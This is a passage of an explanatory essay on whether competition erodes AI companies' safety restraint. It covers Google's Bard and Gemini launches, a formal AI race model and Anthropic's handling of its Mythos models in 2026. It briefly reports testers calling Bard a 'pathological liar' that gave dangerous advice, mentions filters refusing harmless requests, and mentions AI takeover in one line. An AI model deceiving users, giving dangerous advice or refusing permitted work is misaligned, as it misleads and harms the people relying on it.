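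About 80,000 employees had helped test Bard, and Google had invited another 10,000 "trusted testers" from outside. Pichai had asked staff to rewrite the chatbot's bad answers, and he told them in his launch-day memo that "things will go wrong" (Newsio, 2023, reproducing CNBC's report and the memo). *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that a security researcher asked Bard on launch day about the US government's antitrust case against Google, and that Bard's answer expressed hope that the court would break up the company's monopoly.

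The number of testers is good evidence of effort, but the testers reported serious problems. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February, a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it drew nearly 7,000 views. Many readers agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

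Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right, but neither they nor Google offered a direct comparison. The closest comparison on record is an analysis that Google compiled around January 2023. According to the New York Times, it found that Google's tools trailed OpenAI's self-reported results in identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. But detecting such content is only part of what makes a chatbot safe, and Google had two more months to improve.

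#### The model or the threshold

Google could have released Bard without lowering its standard if the chatbot had become much safer since 2022. Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA than the system Google had withheld, and Google was using human feedback to improve it. Pichai wrote in February that the small model needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. In March, after lukewarm reviews, he told Hard Fork that Google had been careful not to release a more capable model before it could handle one, and compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. Both reasons for using a small model may be true, but smaller models are not safer by default, as the smallest LaMDA's scores had shown.

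Google does not appear to have published Bard's results on the LaMDA safety tests, so the improvement in safety cannot be measured. The best comparison is with AI Test Kitchen, which had opened seven months earlier. Both were limited tests of the same family of models, with waiting lists, but AI Test Kitchen confined people to guided exercises, while Bard took questions on any subject, including how to land a plane. If better safety fully explained that difference, reviewers applying the old standard should have been satisfied in March. Two of them reportedly were not, so Google had probably relaxed its standard more than it had improved the model.

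The precautions, a small model and restricted access, also lasted only about seven weeks. In May, Google's *What's ahead for Bard* announced that the company had moved the chatbot to PaLM 2, "a far more capable large language model". Google also dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in more than 180 countries.

### Images of people, from 2022 to Gemini

Google's image generators provide a longer record of a rule change, which began earlier. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says the reviewers of Imagen and Parti worried that pictures of people could lead to deepfakes, scenes of violence, pornography and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked both systems from generating people, even in the first internal tests.

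Employees who tried the generators were disappointed that the systems could not produce pictures of people, especially because similar systems from other companies could. To find a safe way to relax the ban on people, researchers then generated 20,000 faces and checked whether an existing program could recognise the photorealistic ones, meaning those that might pass for a real person. The program did this well, so Google began to allow people in the pictures as long as no face was photorealistic. The company acknowledged that this reduced the danger of deepfakes but not the danger of stereotyping.

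This happened in 2022, probably before ChatGPT came out, so rivals' products were already influencing Google's rules before the code red. But Google loosened the rule in a good way, by first running an experiment on the specific harm the rule was meant to prevent and by keeping the product private while other harms remained.

During 2023 Google weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation from generated images of photorealistic people against the benefits to small businesses and creators who wanted high-quality pictures. Google reported that it had decided to release the technology, "subject to strict testing and clear guardrails". It was also folding its AI reviews into the general system it used to manage business risks. In January 2024 the responsible innovation team lost its leader, and four people told Wired that Google was restructuring the team, according to *Google Splits Up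 a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue.

In February 2024 users of Gemini, as Google had renamed Bard, found that it drew racially diverse Nazis, and non-white figures when asked for medieval Vikings or the pope. Google paused the feature, and Pichai told staff that the images had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, reported that the episode set off a $90 billion selloff in Alphabet's shares.

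The reviewers had been right to worry about how the generators depicted people, but Gemini's error was almost the reverse of the bias they had found. Google's tests in 2022 had shown that Imagen drew too many people with light skin and tended to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Gemini's pictures suggest that Google corrected for that bias without limiting the correction to suitable requests. The reviewers' original ban on people would have prevented the failure, but the looser rule of 2022 would not have, because a picture of a Black Nazi soldier is just as wrong without a photorealistic face.

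The launch is better evidence of inadequate checking than of Google having stopped caring about bias, since a safeguard against bias seems to have caused the problem. Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", a few months after Google had promised strict testing. In the same remarks, he said Gemini was now doing at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered.

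## Does the case show that competition undermines one company's restraint?

People who worry about an AI race often cite Google's reversal as proof that no company can hold back a risky product on its own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Google could have released a product comparable to ChatGPT.
2. It held back at least partly for safety.
3. A rival's release, rather than better evidence of safety, ended the delay.
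4. Other companies in Google's position would do the same.

The best-known argument that competition undermines one company's restraint came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. In May 2023, the week he announced he was leaving Google after ten years, he told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. According to the Times passage carried by 1lurer.am (2023), Google had acted this way only until the previous year, and the companies were now in a competition that might be impossible to stop.

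Two days after that interview, Hinton explained his reasoning at the EmTech Digital conference. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he said the world had enjoyed a "holiday" from about 2017. He said Google had developed the technology first and withheld it to protect its reputation and because it knew there could be bad consequences. But such restraint "can only happen if there's a single leader", he said, and Google had little choice once Microsoft backed OpenAI and released similar technology. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton called the outcome inevitable under capitalism and thought Google had done nothing wrong.

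Hinton knew Google well, but he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he wanted to say good things about the company and would be more credible if he no longer worked there. An account in which Google had no choice is about the most favorable one available to the company. His chronology is also imprecise, because Google declared its code red in December 2022, two months before Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot. OpenAI's release was therefore enough to start the reversal.

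Others drew the same lesson earlier. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *NYT: Google will “recalibrate” the risk of releasing AI*, described Google's plan to accept more risk as evidence that the race was eroding ethics and safety. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that she expected companies to sideline their internal critics as they tried to catch up with OpenAI.

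Some people doubt that the case shows this, for different reasons. Gebru denied that Google's safety staff ever had much power to lose. Pichai thinks Google would have launched a chatbot within months even without ChatGPT. Some researchers share OpenAI's view that a company can assess real harms only by releasing a product to the public. If that view is right, waiting may not have been the safer course.

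### How well Google's record fits the argument

Google had a comparable model but probably not a comparable product. In December 2022 TheWrap described LaMDA as more capable than ChatGPT, but offered no side-by-side test. Riedl, the Georgia Tech computer scientist, said only that the technology under ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. OpenAI's advantage came from human feedback, and reviewers were lukewarm about Bard even after four more months of work. Google could therefore have released a chatbot well before ChatGPT, but a less polished one. The more work that chatbot still needed, the more of the delay was ordinary product development rather than restraint.

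Google held back partly for safety, but safety may have been only a small part of its motive. Concern for its reputation is the best-supported motive. If that was nearly the whole reason, the case shows competition removing a company's fear of embarrassment. That fear protected the public while it lasted, but people who hope that AI companies will restrain themselves usually have a more durable motive in mind.

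The best-supported claim is that a rival's release ended the delay. Google opened Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release, without publishing evidence that the chatbot had become safer. If Pichai's estimate is correct, competition brought a launch forward by a few months, a much smaller effect than overturning a policy.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how a rival can change a company's decision even if the company's product stays the same. Suppose that launching a chatbot would gain Google 3 but lose it 5 in reputation and 2 in advertising, which makes launching 4 worse than waiting. Once a rival launches, the public expects chatbots to make mistakes, so the reputational loss falls to 3. Google loses the advertising whether or not it launches, so that loss no longer affects the decision. Waiting now loses Google another 6 because users leave for the rival.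 Launching is therefore 6 better than waiting.

| | Launch first | Wait while nobody has launched | Launch after a rival | Wait after a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the product | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reputation | −5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Advertising | −2 | 0 | Same either way | Same either way |
| Users lost by waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | −4 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Google waits at first and launches later, though the chatbot is no safer than before.

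Now suppose Google also cares about harm to other people and subtracts an amount *h* from the value of launching. After the rival's launch, launching is worth −*h* and waiting is worth −6, so Google still launches unless *h* is greater than 6. Before the rival's launch, Google would have waited even if *h* were zero, so years of waiting are poor evidence that a company cares about the public.

The reversal is also weaker evidence of indifference to harm than it looks, because a sincerely cautious company might have reversed at the same moment as an indifferent one. Google should count only the harm that its own launch adds. Suppose that harm, *h*, is 8 while nobody else offers a chatbot. If *h* stayed at 8 after ChatGPT launched, Google would keep waiting, since launching would give −8 and waiting −6. But if three quarters of that harm would now happen through ChatGPT anyway, *h* falls to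 2, and launching gives −2, which is better than waiting.

This defense has limits. Google could reach many people who would never have tried ChatGPT, and its entry gave OpenAI and Microsoft a reason to move faster, which is itself a harm. A company that reasoned this way would still want to know how much harm its launch would add. Google's handling of the reviewers' evaluation of Bard is therefore better evidence of its priorities than its decision to launch.

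### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyzed a similar problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), nine years before ChatGPT. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

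A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

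*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions.

Hinton's remark about a single leader is closer to the version in which every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader has safety *s* and is ahead by *Δ*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ* to overtake. Accepting defeat gives the second team an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 allows the leader to keep the risk of disaster to 20%. If the lead shrinks to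 0.1, the risk rises to 90%.

In the model, teams cut their precautions even though they would all lose everything in a disaster, so the result doesn't depend on companies being callous. Google's executives faced a weaker deterrent, because much of the harm from a bad chatbot falls on other people.

However, the model fits Google imperfectly. It has a single winner, whereas Google could launch second and still keep a large business. It also treats safety as something that slows development, but Google had already built LaMDA, and competition changed its decision about whether to release it. More competitors don't always make things worse, either. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take large risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to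 win against a larger field.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 despite objections much like those at Google. In 2022 Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had warned in internal documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, Communications Today reports. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks".

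Schillace's email is the bluntest statement of the competitive pressure in any document in the case, but he wrote it after the Bing launch, so it can't explain the launch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups that October, before ChatGPT came out, and laid off the rest the following March. The company said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. On this evidence, Microsoft was an eager challenger from the start, rather than a company that held back a finished chatbot and then released it under pressure.

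Meta is also a poor match for Google, because it had already been releasing its systems. It kept BlenderBot online in August 2022 even after the chatbot made racist comments. In November it withdrew Galactica, a tool that summarized scientific research, after three days of criticism that the summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased. After ChatGPT succeeded, Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to one employee. The memos are not evidence of what management did.

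Meta's experience supports the idea that the public punished large companies more harshly. A Google employee said in the Philadelphia Inquirer article that people thought OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. That would help explain why Google saw a risk in the same kind of product that OpenAI saw as an opportunity.

### Anthropic in 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a much closer match. It finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 staff. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said of the decision, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

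Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month that Google opened Bard. NDTV reported that Amodei described the reasoning on a podcast in February 2026. He said that once another company had started the arms race, Anthropic could release its own model, and "probably the world gained a few months". He thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

Both accounts rest largely on Amodei's word, and they make his company look good. Still, Anthropic had no search business or famous brand to protect, so the explanations that fit Google best don't apply to it. Like Google, it ended its restraint after a rival's release. But Amodei said he wanted to avoid starting a race, and waiting could no longer achieve that. As in the invented example, his decision is consistent with both sincere caution and competitive pressure.

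Anthropic has reportedly since changed its safety pledge and now promises to delay dangerous models only while it believes it has "a significant lead". This comes from *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* in Atlas Daily, a weak source relaying another outlet's report. If the report is accurate, the policy closely resembles how the leader behaves in the race model.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Claude Mythos is a harder test of the claim that other companies would do as Google did, because a rival caught up quickly and the danger was specific. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser, and criminals could use such flaws to break into computers. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Google and Microsoft,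 and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous output from models of this class.

Anthropic estimated that no other company would release a model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos's for six to 18 months. Within four weeks, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos had completed the attack.

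OpenAI also restricted the dangerous uses, but it withheld less of the product. The public could use GPT-5.5 with strict guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in May the company offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer security requests, rather than to improve its hacking ability.

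On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said the company released it because it was more confident in the guardrails (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). By her account, the delay ended because safety had improved, which is also what should have ended Google's delay with Bard.

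Outsiders can't tell how much the timing of Fable 5's release was due to testing and how much to business. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. The release can perhaps be reconciled with the earlier statement, because Anthropic had wanted filters that were both strong and precise, and it accepted that Fable 5's filters would block some harmless requests.

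The less restricted version is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the program in June, but in November it was still offering Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations, long after OpenAI had shown similar abilities. Restraint was easier for Anthropic than it had been for Google in 2022, though. Filters let Anthropic sell most of the product while withholding the dangerous part, so waiting cost it less, and OpenAI was restricting the same uses. Axios reported that the White House had also urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, so the restraint wasn't entirely unilateral.

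Other companies therefore don't always reverse course as Google did. A company seems most likely to yield to competition when restraint means abandoning a whole market, and less likely when it can withhold one dangerous use and sell the rest.

### What withholding could not stop

Google withheld its LaMDA chatbot but kept publishing the research behind it. Withholding LaMDA could delay Google's product, but it could not stop OpenAI from building its own chatbot.

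Employees who left Google also took knowledge with them. De Freitas and Shazeer left for Character.AI, and other researchers joined startups such as Cohere, Adept and Inflection. David Ha, a researcher who had recently left Google, warned that the company could be remembered for training a generation of researchers who went on to deploy the technology elsewhere. The delay had helped drive some of them out, so withholding the product was partly self-defeating.

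Google was less willing to publish criticism. According to Communications Today, in January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper arguing that the largest models posed unusual privacy and security risks. He released it through École Polytechnique, a French university, so Google's refusal did not keep the research from the public.

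The case therefore tests a fairly weak form of restraint. Google might have gained more time by also keeping its methods secret, but then other researchers could not have used them, and former employees would still have known how they worked.

### Rules that bind every competitor

If a rule bound every company, none would lose users to a rival by waiting. In the invented example, Google preferred to wait if everyone else did too, so it needed only an assurance that nobody else would launch. The prisoner's dilemma, to which Amodei compared his decision in 2022, is different because each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did.

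Suppose a startup also gains 3 from launching, but risks only 1 in reputation and has no advertising to lose. Launching is worth 2 to it even if everyone else waits, so a promise among the established companies would not have been enough. An agreement would have had to include OpenAI and give it a reason to comply. Because the methods were public, the agreement would also have had to cover companies that did not yet exist.

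Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and shared aims could reduce enmity, and that agreements could then move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. Hinton thought a pause had no chance, but he hoped the United States and China might cooperate against an AI takeover because it would be bad for both. That reasoning applies less well to chatbots like LaMDA, whose faults did not threaten every competitor equally.

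Voluntary policies are a middle course. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and argued that governments should set the thresholds. Google's experience supports his worry, but it doesn't show where governments should set those thresholds, or that a rule keeping all chatbots private in 2022 would have done more good than harm. Such a rule would have denied people the benefits of chatbots and denied developers public feedback.

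Government action can also fall on one company alone. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new frontier model releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

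The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). While the order was in force, Anthropic's customers could still turn to rival models such as GPT-5.5, so the order did not solve the competitive problem.
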